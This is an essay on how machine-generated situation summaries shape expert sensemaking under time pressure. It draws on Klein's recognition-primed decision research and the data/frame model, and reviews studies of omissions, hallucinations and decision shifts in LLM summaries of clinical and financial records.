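# How machine-generated summaries change expert sensemaking under time pressure

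## How experts read a situation, and what a machine summary gives them

A situation summary is a short account of a current case or event that a machine produces from records, reports, speech or sensor data. Doctors, intelligence analysts, military commanders and engineers who handle software outages increasingly read one before they look at anything else. Psychologists call the work that follows sensemaking. People interpret the data through a frame, which is a story, map or pattern that determines which facts they treat as relevant, and they also fit the frame to the data.

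Suppose a seventy-year-old man arrives at a crowded emergency department one night, short of breath. His record runs to several hundred pages, but the doctor sees an accurate five-line summary that lists heart failure, two admissions this year for fluid on the lungs, and a prescription for water tablets that he did not renew. She goes to the bedside expecting fluid on the lungs. If that is the problem, the summary has saved her ten minutes. If he instead has a blood clot in the lung after a long flight that nobody has recorded yet, she has to reject the explanation the summary suggested before she can reach the right one.

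Experts under time pressure recognise what kind of situation they face, and they revise that view when it turns out to be wrong. Whether a machine summary helps, hinders or displaces this work depends on how experts do it without a machine. Much of what researchers know about that comes from studying firefighters.

### Recognition on the fireground

Naturalistic decision making is the study of how experienced people decide in real settings, under time pressure, high stakes and uncertainty. It developed in the 1970s and 1980s in opposition to an older model from mathematics and game theory, in which a good decision maker lists the options, scores each one on several dimensions and picks the one with the best score. In *Naturalistic Decision Making*, a review for designers of control rooms, cockpits and similar workplaces, Klein (1993) writes that engineers built decision aids on the older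 model, but operators avoided them because the aids required a different way of thinking from their own. In the settings Klein considered, goals are vague and shift during the job, information is missing or wrong, and often no written procedure fits.

The founding field study is *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988). The researchers interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years of experience, about 32 incidents that had tested them. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and asked about every point where the officer could have acted differently, 156 in all, to learn what else he had considered and why he chose as he did.

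The researchers expected to hear about hard choices but heard about almost none. At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and responded in the usual way. At 11, he had to invent a course of action for an unfamiliar situation. He weighed options against each other at only 18, and 8 of those came from a single fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for nearly a week and was beyond the local crews' experience. About 78 percent of the decisions took less than a minute.

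The recognition-primed decision model came from these interviews. The commander picks up cues, such as the colour of the smoke or the give of a roof underfoot, and recognises the situation as a familiar type. He then knows which goals make sense, which cues deserve attention, what should happen next, and what action is usual. He imagines carrying out that action in this building with this crew, a step Klein calls mental simulation. If the imagined action works, he gives the order. If it runs into trouble, he adjusts it or drops it and tries the next most typical one. He does not compare options side by side at any stage.

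One of the rescues shows the whole sequence in under a minute. A semi-conscious woman hung face down on the metal supports of a highway sign, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The standard tool was a harness that fastens from the front. The commander imagined turning her over to fasten it, saw that she and his crew might fall, and rejected the idea. The standard second choice, a rescue strap, had the same problem. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which can buckle from behind, and called for one at once. But the belt was sized for a firefighter in a heavy coat, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Taking the first workable option can mean missing a simpler one, and the commander thought only afterwards of a plain rope, which would have worked better.

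Expectations matter as much as the action, because an expert finds out that he has misread the scene when an expectation fails. In another incident, an officer led his men into a burning house and hosed what seemed to be the source of the fire at the back, but the water had less effect than it should have. The room was also growing very hot and oddly quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues concluded that he had reacted to a mismatch, because the heat on his skin, the lack of noise and the weak effect of the water did not fit together as they had in the fires he knew.

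By 1993 Klein had extended the model to situations that an expert does not immediately recognize, in which the expert uses mental simulation to explain events as well as to test actions. His example is the captain of an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf in 1988. Two Iranian fighters circled closer and closer, and the leader locked its fire-control radar onto one of the American ships, an act that would have justified shooting. The captain tried to imagine why a pilot who meant to attack would first make himself so conspicuous, and he could not. Everything the pilots did was consistent with harassment. So he held fire, broke the radar lock, sent warnings, and set the range at which he would change his mind. Once he had decided what the pilots intended, the choice of action was nearly obvious. Klein thought that assessing the situation was generally the most important part of a decision,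 and that designers had neglected it.

The interviews rely on officers' memories and their own accounts of their thinking. The researchers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves before a moment counted as a decision point, and they did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. They studied how commanders decide but did not assess whether the decisions were good. The interviews are therefore good evidence that experts work by recognition, but weaker evidence that recognition leads to good decisions. To support the latter claim, Klein cites a later study of chess players, which found, as the model predicted, that the first move experienced players consider tends to be plausible. He also reports that the model describes the decisions of tank platoon leaders, intensive care nurses and airline pilots.

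### Fitting data to a frame

Experts handle situations that look familiar by recognizing them. The data/frame model describes what people do when something does not fit, or when they cannot yet tell what they are looking at. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) presents the model, which was developed for the US Army between 2001 and 2004. The researchers worked mainly with information operations officers, whose job is to understand and influence what people in a conflict zone believe and do.

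*Understanding “Influence”* (Pontis and Blandford, 2015), which tests the model on academic researchers, lists four kinds of frame: a story for a chain of events, a map for places and distances, a script for people's roles, and a plan for intended actions. One or two early facts, or at most three or four, bring a frame to mind before the person has gathered all the facts. The report by Sieck and colleagues calls these early facts anchors. The frame then guides what the person looks for, how she interprets each fact, and what she dismisses as noise. On this account, what counts as data depends on the frame, so a spongy roof is a datum to someone who has a frame in which roofs burn from below.

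An army captain's attempt to explain a helicopter collision shows how anchors shape sensemaking. Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, an essay on a business-learning site, quotes the case from a 2007 book chapter by Klein and others. At first the captain knew only that the accident had happened at night, and he suspected that night-vision goggles had let one aircraft drift into another. Then he heard that the weather had been bad, and his explanation shifted to the clouds. Then he learned that all the helicopters had been flying below the clouds, and that the rearmost had carried a load on a sling, which makes it hard to slow down. The weather no longer mattered to his explanation. Now he was bothered by why anyone had put the least agile aircraft at the back, a question he could hardly have asked while he was thinking about goggles.

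Sieck and colleagues distinguish six activities in sensemaking: elaborating a frame, questioning it, preserving it, comparing frames, seeking a frame and reframing. Their chapter also contains a nurse's account of an afternoon in a neonatal intensive care unit. A reader can find all six activities in it, although the nurse only describes what happened.

The nurse's initial frame was that the premature baby was doing well. *Elaborating* a frame means filling it out with further facts and inferences. Hers included good laboratory results, no drip, and pauses in breathing that ended when somebody stimulated the baby. At half past two the mother came to hold her baby, and the baby just lay there. When they lifted the baby's arm, it dropped. *Questioning* a frame means noticing that the data don't fit it. The monitor readings and blood pressure were normal, and the nurse's doubts rested entirely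 on knowing how this baby usually behaved.

*Preserving* a frame means explaining the awkward fact away or playing it down. Around four o'clock the nurse found a large amount of undigested food in the baby's stomach and supposed that the feed had not settled because the mother had been holding her. By five the baby was grey, with blue rings around her eyes, a swollen abdomen and more frequent pauses in breathing. Even these signs might have meant only that she needed to pass a stool. *Comparing* frames means considering two explanations and looking for evidence that separates them. The staff now gave the baby suppositories, which served as such a test whether or not anyone intended it. The swelling went down, but her colour and breathing did not improve.

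*Seeking* a frame means looking for new anchors for an explanation once the old one no longer holds. It is the hardest of the six to see in the nurse's story, but the poor blood gas reading and the doctor's order to repeat the laboratory work probably belong here. *Reframing* means replacing the frame with another that explains the data better. In this case, the new frame was that the baby had an infection. The limp arm and the undigested food, which had each seemed a small oddity, were now signs of the same thing, and the goal for the nurse's shift changed from feeding a healthy child to treating a sick one. The laboratory confirmed the infection only after the staff had concluded that the baby was in trouble.

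The activities have no fixed order, and a person may need only one or two of them. Their number also varies between accounts. Pontis and Blandford list seven because they treat the first matching of data to a frame as a separate activity. In experiments with situation reports and with anomalous scenarios, Sieck and colleagues found that experts and novices go through much the same activities, but experts bring richer knowledge to them and ask better questions when something looks odd. That difference matters more for summaries than the number of activities does. The nurse could doubt a set of normal readings because she had firm expectations about this child. A colleague on her first day in the unit would have had only the normal readings to go on.

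### Summaries and recommendations

A situation summary is an account of the case, while a recommendation is a proposed diagnosis or action. In the process that Klein described, a recommendation reaches the expert at the end, when she can compare it with her own reading of the case, if she has one, but a summary reaches her at the beginning, among the cues, before she has formed any reading.

Klein made a related distinction in 1993, when the machines in question were expert systems and radar displays. He argued that helping a person assess a situation calls for a different design from helping her choose an action, and that an aid that plays down assessment and emphasizes choice can make performance worse. He gave the example of a surveillance aircraft whose crew must decide how to respond when an enemy fighter appears. The right response depends, among other things, on how much the mission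 matters at that moment, how far the crew trusts its escorts and the pilot's skill. A system that calculated distances and told the operator what to do would therefore not help. The operator needs a system that lets him consider all these factors together.

Some machine outputs are hard to class as either a summary or a recommendation. An information synthesis is a display that, like a summary, organises the facts of a case without recommending anything, but it need not put them into sentences or leave many of them out. An example is a chart of a patient's temperature, fluids and drugs on one time axis. A summary can also become a recommendation if "breathless, history of heart failure" is changed to "breathless, probably heart failure again", which names a diagnosis, and a reader in a hurry may not notice the difference. The distinction is still worth keeping, because an experiment in which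 doctors accept or reject a suggested diagnosis shows how their reasoning ends but little about how it begins.

Machine-written summaries are now common. Vendors of hospital record systems offer clinicians generated summaries of patients' charts, and vendors of incident-management software offer running summaries of outages, so that an engineer who joins an hour late does not have to read the whole conversation. In intelligence work, the idea predates the language models that now write these summaries. In 2007, Sieck and colleagues described efforts to build tools that would condense large amounts of raw data so that analysts would deal only with a summary record.

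### Help with reading, or framing done in advance

One argument for machine summaries is that experts under time pressure have little attention to spare. The fire officers made most of their decisions in less than a minute, and gathering information took time they could not get back. One commander went down alone into the lower basement of a restaurant to see what he was dealing with, because he thought he would be quicker without a hose crew. He found the fire, but then had to find his way out, run up several flights of stairs, collect the crew and lead them back down. Two accurate lines about where the fire was would have helped him a great deal without diminishing his skill, which lay in knowing what to do about a fire in such a place.

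The same goes for facts scattered over time. In the nurse's account, the baby's temperature was only a little lower than normal. Her abdomen had grown by two centimetres since the early morning, and a few cubic centimetres of food were left in her stomach, where usually there was none. None of these signs is alarming on its own. A summary that put them in one sentence in the late afternoon, next to a count of the breathing pauses, might have brought the infection to mind sooner, and it would have helped most if the nurse on duty had not known the baby. The Army experiments suggest that expertise consists largely of the knowledge people bring to the facts. If so, a machine that gathers the facts leaves that knowledge with the experts and gives them more time to use it.

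Those who expect displacement would answer that fetching the facts was part of the expertise. Condensing a case requires deciding which facts are relevant, and in the data/frame model, that is what a frame does. The selection of facts in a summary therefore reflects some view of what kind of case this is, even if no sentence states that view. The reader then takes her first anchors from that selection. One or two facts are enough to bring a frame to mind, so the opening line alone may give her one, and that frame then guides everything she looks for, including what she asks the patient.

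The nurse's case supports this side of the argument equally well. At half past two, an accurate summary of the baby's chart would have included good laboratory results, normal monitor readings, normal blood pressure and a child who was tolerating her feeds. Every item supports the frame that the nurse was about to doubt. The only evidence against it was that the baby's arm fell back onto the bed, which no instrument in the room measured. The same summary tool therefore looks poor at half past two and useful two hours later, once the trouble had begun to show in what people record. Much of the disagreement probably arises from differences in whether the cue that decides the case has reached the record by the time the machine reads it.

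Sieck and colleagues thought that some tools for condensing data would undoubtedly help analysts, perhaps by revealing patterns that nobody had seen. But they called it a mistake to believe that a tool could take over sensemaking or "directly transmit understanding" to its user. However polished the output, the analyst interprets it through her own frames and can question it like any other data. The tool changes the data she works with, but she still has to make sense of it. They concluded that designers should support that work instead of trying to bypass it, for instance with tools that help analysts think through the facts they already have.

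This view is reassuring about displacement, perhaps more than it should be. Sieck and colleagues derived it from their model and did not test it by giving analysts condensed material. They had in mind tools such as social network analysis, which produces a diagram of who talks to whom and leaves most of the interpreting to the viewer. A generated paragraph leaves less to interpret. A frame can be a story, and "known heart failure, stopped his tablets, now breathless" is already a story, with a cause and an effect. The emergency doctor is as free to question that sentence as the analyst is to question a diagram, but she has to realize that it contains something to question.

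## What is lost and added when a machine condenses a situation

The emergency doctor's five lines summarized several hundred pages. A person or machine condensing that much text has to choose facts, merge related ones, reword them and put them in order. A language model writes the summary word by word in a single pass, rather than taking these steps one after another. The steps are still a convenient way to sort its errors, because each can make a summary differ from its source in a different way.

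A bad choice of what to include produces an omission, where the summary leaves out a fact from the source that matters to the decision. Merging can combine things that the source kept separate. Rewording can drop a qualifier or state a possibility as fact, and ordering can shift the emphasis or obscure which event came last. The model can also add something that isn't in the source, which researchers call a hallucination.

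### Choosing facts without knowing the question

Doctors who try these tools complain mostly about what is missing. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians in San Diego test the summary function of their hospital's record system on recent patients. Their comments on 147 summaries included 46 complaints about missing information and 5 about false information. One summary left out that the patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although one of its source notes listed them. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and could take in only a few notes at a time, a limit that newer models have largely removed. Kahl and colleagues also suspected a cause that a bigger model would not fix. The tool used one fixed prompt everywhere, while emergency physicians and family doctors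 look for different things in the same record.

An older argument explains why a single prompt could hardly have suited both. In *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?*, a report for the US Air Force on the flood of material reaching intelligence analysts, Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) argue that there are "no facts of fixed significance". During the civil war in Zaire in 1997, many reports contained the same basic fact, that a town had fallen to the rebels, but its significance varied. The fall of Lubutu meant that the rebels were chasing refugees from a rival ethnic group, while the fall of Lubumbashi mattered because of minerals. The fall of Kasindi showed that Ugandan forces had crossed the border, and the fall of Kisangani showed that the rebels could defeat the government's army. A summary reporting only that four more towns had fallen would have been accurate but nearly useless,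 because it would have omitted what each capture meant.

Their other main example is a message that a valve is closed. This may be a routine status report. If the valve should be open in the plant's current mode, the message indicates a fault, and if a reservoir depends on that pipe, it indicates a threat to the supply, unless another pipe is filling the reservoir. What an alarm means also depends on the operator's own thinking. When everything seems normal, an alarm signals trouble, but once he has settled on a diagnosis and begun to act on it, the same alarm may be the first hint that the diagnosis is wrong.

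Any rule that discards usually unimportant information will sometimes discard something important. Woods and colleagues call this problem the context catch. They mention a nuclear accident scenario that operators find hard because the critical reading is one they can normally ignore. Later events can also change how important an old fact is. Early reports about Laurent Kabila would have looked minor until he emerged as leader of the Zairean rebels and his old ties to Ugandan and Rwandan leaders became a key to the war.

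Woods and colleagues argued that judging relevance does not become easier when a machine does it. When engineers connected diagnostic programs to live sensors in the mid-1980s, the programs responded to every change in the data and bogged down. They kept up only after the engineers added a layer that picked out unexpected changes, which required a model of what was affecting the plant at the time.

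Part of this argument is out of date. The filters and keyword searches of the 1990s could not take context into account, but a language model that reads a whole record can connect a swollen leg in one note with a long flight in another. The model still lacks the context in the reader's head, such as what she suspects, what she has just seen at the bedside, and what she is about to do. A prompt can supply some of that if somebody thinks to include it. A colleague writing a handoff note has the same difficulty, though he often knows who will read it and why.

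Judgements of importance are unstable when nobody has specified the purpose. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two advanced models grade the same clinical details by importance. The models agreed barely more than they would by chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a larger comparison where two models followed a written rubric, kappa was 0.66.

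Physicians also disagree about which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences of a record a clinician would have put in the summary. A sentence counted as a candidate omission if it ranked among the 100 most likely to be included but the machine-written summary did not cover it. Two physicians then reviewed the ten strongest candidates for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one physician confirmed 141 of the 250 as clinically meaningful, an average of 5.6 per summary, but both confirmed only 71, or 2.8 per summary. Still, 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both confirmed. The reviewers saw no decoys, so a tendency to say yes would have inflated both figures, and the study did not check human-written summaries in the same way.

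The amount lost probably also depends on how much the machine has to shorten the source. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had Llama 3.3, an openly available model, summarise five kinds of medical text. GPT-5 then labelled the errors, using human-written summaries to judge what was important.

| Source text | Sentences in the source (average) | Compression | Omission rate per sentence | Hallucination rate per sentence |
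|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 1.6-fold | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 1.8-fold | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| Notes from one hospital stay | 115 | 6.7-fold | 48.6% | 6.1% |
| Multi-note discharge records | 359 | 10.0-fold | 61.0% | 8.5% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 12.9-fold | 43.5% | 4.4% |

Omissions are four to six times as common in the heavily compressed texts, while hallucinations hardly vary. The texts differ in kind as well as in length, so compression may not explain the whole difference. Any summary a tenth as long as its source, including one written by a person, has to leave out something useful. But experts most want a summary when the record is huge and they have no time, and those situations are in the lower rows of the table.

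### Merging, rewording and ordering

Merging errors are hard to spot because every word may come from the source. *From Tokens to Semantics*, a 2026 paper on detecting hallucinations, describes how to write texts that tend to induce such errors. In its example, a bank expands its equities desk in London and, in the next sentence, opens a fixed-income operation in Frankfurt. A careless summary that has the bank expanding "equities and fixed-income operations in London and Frankfurt" wrongly implies that Frankfurt has an equities desk.

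Merging two facts is worse when the summary also adds a causal link between them. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, report a GPT-4 summary in which a doctor decided to increase a patient's diabetes medicine "due to worsening control". The record contained the increase and a history of diabetes, but the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test that measures control had not yet been done.

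Rewording changes how sure the text sounds. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that when a model condensed transcripts of Japanese medical videos, conversational signs of doubt mostly disappeared, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. This is a problem when summarising radio traffic or a call between engineers, where people say "I think" and "sort of" far more often than "the evidence suggests". A changed word can also alter severity. One of the San Diego physicians noticed that a summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate, when a cardiologist had described it as severe.

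People also turn tentative statements into definite ones when they summarise. In a consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, a doctor told the patient "i think you've got a little contusion", and the clinician-written note recorded a definite diagnosis. In summaries of scientific papers, at least, machines have overstated more often than people. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared summaries of 100 medical articles by several language models with summaries that people had written for a medical journal's digest. The human summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions, but the odds of a machine summary containing them were almost five times those of a human summary.

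Machine summaries can get the order of events wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 condensed doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits, typically about 800 words each, into discharge summaries of about 235 words. One summary gave the final plan as waiting for laboratory results and psychiatric advice, which had been the plan at a shift change. The note also contained the actual final plan, which was that the patient could safely go home.

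Emphasis is harder to mark as right or wrong. In *Generative AI Summaries to Facilitate ED Handoff*, Genes, Simon and colleagues asked emergency clinicians in New York to check GPT-4 summaries of 50 patients who were moving to a ward. Most liked the summaries, and safety concerns arose in 6 percent of cases. The clinicians made six comments about omitted medicines, results or other essentials, and disagreed eight times with how a summary described the patient's stability, vital signs or tests. Calling a patient "stable" is a judgement that affects how soon the next doctor comes to look. The study had no human-written summaries for comparison, and the senders, who already knew the patients, rated the handoffs.

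Williams and colleagues checked 100 discharge summaries written by GPT-4. Reviewers found hallucinations in 42, omissions in 47 and no errors in 33. The hallucination figure overstates the danger, because the most common kind was GPT-4 filling in words that the hospital had blacked out to protect privacy. The second most common was follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged.

The average potential for harm was low, 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. Three errors scored 4 or more, which means possible permanent harm. In one, GPT-4 filled a blacked-out passage with vertigo "likely due to a stroke" when the patient had a migraine. The other two errors were omitting an eye pressure measurement and omitting that staff had raised a stroke alert.

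### Six facts, one of which does not fit

A low average can include a few serious errors, which is a general problem with scoring summaries. Suppose the breathless seventy-year-old's record contains six facts that bear on the decision. Five point to heart failure: the old diagnosis, this year's two admissions, the lapsed prescription, an enlarged heart on his last X-ray, and breathlessness that gets worse when he lies flat. The sixth is the triage nurse's note that only his left calf is swollen and that the swelling began after a flight. This points to a clot, because heart failure usually swells both legs.

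If each fact independently has the same chance *r* of appearing in the summary, the reader sees all six with probability *r*⁶, and the summary omits the calf with probability 1 − *r*.

| Chance that each fact survives | Reader sees all six facts | The contradicting fact is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 1% |
| 95% | 74% | 5% |
| 90% | 53% | 10% |
| 80% | 26% | 20% |

If a tool keeps each of six important facts 90 percent of the time, and each loss is independent of the others, only about half of its summaries will contain all six. If the losses were instead concentrated in a few very bad summaries, as many as 90 percent could be complete. If no summary ever lost more than one fact, 40 percent would be complete.

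The last column matters more to the patient, and it is probably too optimistic because it assumes the summary is as likely to keep the calf as any other fact. Suppose instead that the summary keeps each of the five supporting facts 98 percent of the time and the calf only half the time. Average retention is still 90 percent, since (5 × 0.98 + 0.50) ÷ 6 = 0.90. But in half of cases, rather than a tenth, the doctor now misses the one fact that could have made her doubt the diagnosis. A summary that omits only the calf scores five out of six, the same as one that omits only the X-ray.

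There is some reason to expect such a gap. Heart failure will appear in almost every note in this man's record, while the nurse mentioned the calf once. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove individual facts completely from clinical notes, 44 percent of their attempts failed, mostly because the fact appeared again elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Repetition makes a fact harder to lose, and a new observation has had no time to be repeated. But a model may include an odd detail because it is odd. None of these medical studies separately measured how often summaries keep facts that contradict the leading explanation.

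### Measuring fidelity

The example also shows why it matters which score a developer reports. One common measure is the share of statements in the summary that the source supports. The heart failure summary without the calf would score 100 percent, because everything in it is true. Coverage is the share of important source facts that reach the summary, so somebody must first decide which facts are important. Older automatic scores such as ROUGE-L count the words that a summary shares, in the same order, with one that a person wrote. More recent methods use checklists of specific questions. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions on certainty alone, including whether the summary presents a speculative idea as an established fact.

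Since people cannot grade thousands of summaries, developers increasingly use another language model to do it. Fox and colleagues, who work at a company that evaluates AI systems, tested this approach on 500 pairs of clinical notes. The notes in each pair were identical except for a single error in one, and the researchers measured how often the grading model gave the flawed note the lower score. Across eight grader designs, it did so for 79 to 94 percent of errors that added or altered something, but for only 50 to 63 percent of omissions, where random guessing would score 50 percent.

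Their explanation is that an added falsehood gives the grader a sentence to check, whereas an omission does not. Rewording the instructions and letting several graders vote did not help much. Results improved when the grader first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note, but the two best methods still caught only 25 and 37 percent of the notes with omissions. An automatic grader's quality score is therefore least informative about omissions, the most common type of error. These results do not show how well human readers check a summary in a hurry.

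Another approach tests whether a summary leads to the same decision as its source, without checking individual facts. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, applied this test to financial documents. They had GPT-5.4 mini condense management's discussion of results from 300 quarterly filings by large American companies, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors, into 20 bullet points each, about 4 percent of the original length. Two other models then read either the source or the summary and estimated how likely the shares were to fall, stay roughly level or rise over the next quarter. The researchers counted a decision as "flipped" if the summary and the source produced different most likely outcomes.

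A model can reach different decisions when it reads the same text twice, so Lee and colleagues also had the models reread the full source. Rereading flipped 7.0 percent of decisions on filings and 5.7 percent of those on calls, compared with 31.5 and 24.9 percent when the models read summaries. For filings, the probabilities shifted by an average of 0.153 with summaries and 0.050 on rereading, measured by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities). Allowing the summariser up to 40 bullet points reduced the shift, but decisions still flipped much more often than on rereading. Decisions also depended on which model wrote the summary, and differed between any two summarisers for about one document in four.

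Even summaries without falsehoods could have this effect. Lee and colleagues sorted the facts in the filings into headlines (such as a rise in sales), background boilerplate, and context needed to interpret a headline (such as a caveat or a comparison with last year). Context made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but only 9 percent of those in the summaries. When the researchers put the missing context back into summaries that had flipped a decision, 37 percent of the decisions returned to the original. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored 16 to 19 percent. The gap was smaller for the calls, whose summaries had kept more of the context.

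On one call, for example, management at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin described the business it might win from Golden Dome, an American missile defence programme, as still fluid and impossible to quantify. It also warned that older programmes, on which it had already taken losses, might cause more trouble. One summary listed Golden Dome among the main new sources of growth and left out the warning, and a deciding model went from neutral to optimistic. The same model stayed neutral with another summary that kept both the uncertainty about Golden Dome and the warning.

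This is the most direct evidence that a fluent and largely accurate summary can change a decision, but the decisions were made by machines told to use only the text. A human analyst who had followed Lockheed for ten years would know about the troubled programmes and might notice that the summary had left them out. The study also didn't test digests by human analysts, who would also have had to drop most of the caveats to fit into 20 bullet points. And a flip means that the model's decision differed from the one it made after reading the full source, but that full-source decision may itself have been wrong.

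### How human summaries compare

Without a machine's summary, the doctor would get one from a tired colleague, or none. In the fullest comparison, by Shemtob and colleagues, seven British family doctors invented 70 patient records, each with ten consultations over at least two years. For every record, GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record each wrote a summary of about 100 words from the same instructions. Three other doctors, who could consult the full record, rated both summaries without being told which was which. The doctors' summaries averaged 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's 7.00, a small but statistically significant difference.

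Raters thought GPT-4 was less likely than the doctors to leave out something important, but they agreed that a summary contained nothing superfluous in only 41 percent of ratings for GPT-4, compared with 92 percent for the doctors. They found 12 inaccuracies in the doctors' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's. The doctors needed a median of seven minutes just to read a record, in a system where an appointment lasts ten, while GPT-4 took 16 seconds to produce a summary. The blinding was weak, since raters correctly guessed who had written a summary about 90 percent of the time. All the raters had also co-written the study.

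In emergency medicine, where the time pressure is greater, the machine did better. Doctors there sum up a patient in a "one-liner", a sentence or so on the history and the current problem. *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department* reports how 21 emergency physicians compared machine-written and physician-written one-liners for 99 visits in San Francisco, again without knowing the author. The machine's lines scored higher on five-point scales for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and usefulness (3.88 against 3.21). Overall preferences were closer, with 50.5 percent for the machine, 38.4 percent for the physician and the rest tied. Physicians' lines sometimes lacked key details but had more contextual nuance, as the argument of Woods and colleagues would predict of writers who know what the line is for.

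Other comparisons favour people. In *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, human-written summaries of consultations were more correct than the models' summaries and better conveyed what mattered to the patient. But the human summaries were gold-standard texts written for the study, a higher bar than the notes a doctor types between patients. Ordinary clinical notes can be poor. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations and found a material discrepancy in every one. The notes averaged about 11 discrepancies in one collection and 7 in the other, most commonly missing facts.

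In both blinded comparisons, machine summaries were about as complete as human ones, so their omission counts don't prove that doctors would be better off with human summaries. The family-practice study also used GPT-4, which is now an old model. But we can't tell from the ratings whether machines and people leave out the same facts. A physician might leave out an old operation because she judges that the patient's breathing matters more tonight, and raters with a checklist would still count that as an omission.

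### When one summary feeds the next

A chart summary may go into a handoff note, and the handoff note into a discharge summary, which another model reads at the next visit. If each round of condensing had a 90 percent chance of keeping the swollen calf, the calf would still be mentioned after three rounds in 73 percent of cases. Something a model adds can also be carried into later notes. For example, a patient may keep asking whether a cancer has returned, and the doctor may, for that reason alone, write that it is unlikely. A model may then list a recurrence among the possibilities under consideration.

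*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) calls this a diagnostic overcall and tests how far it spreads, using the records of 300 hospital admissions that predate language models. In each test, one model rephrased a passage of a doctor's or nurse's note, then made a second version that also mentioned, as a mere possibility, a diagnosis found nowhere in the record. Another model summarised the hospital stay from the whole record, which included one version or the other. Because the versions differed only in the added diagnosis, the researchers could attribute its appearance in the summary to that mention.

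The main reading model carried the diagnosis over in 24.6 percent of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1 percent when it does not. The rates for five other models ranged from 2.5 to 31.2 percent, and the two models that summarized the original records most accurately did so most often. Standard quality scores barely changed, because one extra possible diagnosis makes little difference to a page of text.

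The summaries almost always preserved the doubt itself, presenting the possible diagnosis as confirmed in at most 0.6 percent of cases. Studies of lost qualifiers might suggest a much higher rate, but the prompt had told the models to hedge whatever the notes hedged, and not every hospital's prompt will do so.

Liu and colleagues also inserted whole machine-written summaries into the records, making up as much as half of the text. The final summaries became slightly but consistently worse, while the same amount of text copied from earlier human notes did little harm. Copied notes that a model had rephrased also had almost no effect, so the damage came from the content of the machine summaries, not their style. The experiment covered a single round of rereading, and nobody has yet followed real records through several rounds.

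Its measure of overcalls is also rough. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the cases and thought that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported and that most of the others were reasonable given the record. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician expected five of the seven to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

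## Recognising patterns from a summary instead of from the situation

Even a faithful summary can contain only what somebody wrote down or an instrument measured. Experts also go by how something looks or feels, how fast it is changing, whether several small signs have appeared together, and whether something they expected is missing. The officer who ordered his crew out of the burning house relied on nearly all of these cues, and a written report of the fire would probably not have mentioned that the room was too quiet.

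### Signs the nurses could not name

Klein describes a 1989 study by Crandall and Calderwood of nurses who cared for babies weighing only a few pounds. The nurses could often tell that a baby was developing an infection before blood tests showed a problem, and at that size starting antibiotics early could decide whether the baby survived. When asked how they did it, the nurses credited experience or intuition, so the researchers had to take them through particular cases in detail to find out which cues they relied on. Some of these cues had never been mentioned in medical or nursing publications. The head of the unit then asked Crandall to come back and teach the staff the cues she had learned from these nurses.

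A machine-generated summary of these babies' charts would probably have left out such cues, since nurses are unlikely to write down what they cannot name. But once the researchers had named the cues, the unit could have added them to its charting forms, and a summary could then have included them.

Other cues are easy to name but mean little on their own. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 nurses in three hospitals about necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease of premature babies in which part of the bowel becomes infected and dies. It killed 20 to 40 percent of the babies who developed it. The early signs include a slightly larger belly, food left in the stomach and traces of blood in the stool. Most of these signs appear at some point in any baby's stay, and a nurse can nearly always explain away one that appears alone.

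The nurses watched for combinations of signs. A nurse who saw one or two of the early gut signs became mildly suspicious and looked for more. If she found at least two, along with signs of infection such as a change in colour, less movement or more pauses in breathing, she usually told a doctor or the charge nurse so that they could stop the feeds. A hard or discoloured belly, or visible blood in the stool, meant the baby needed immediate attention. A growing belly was a poor guide on its own, since nurses mentioned it at 45 percent of the points where their concern was at the second of four levels and 44 percent of those where it was at the third.

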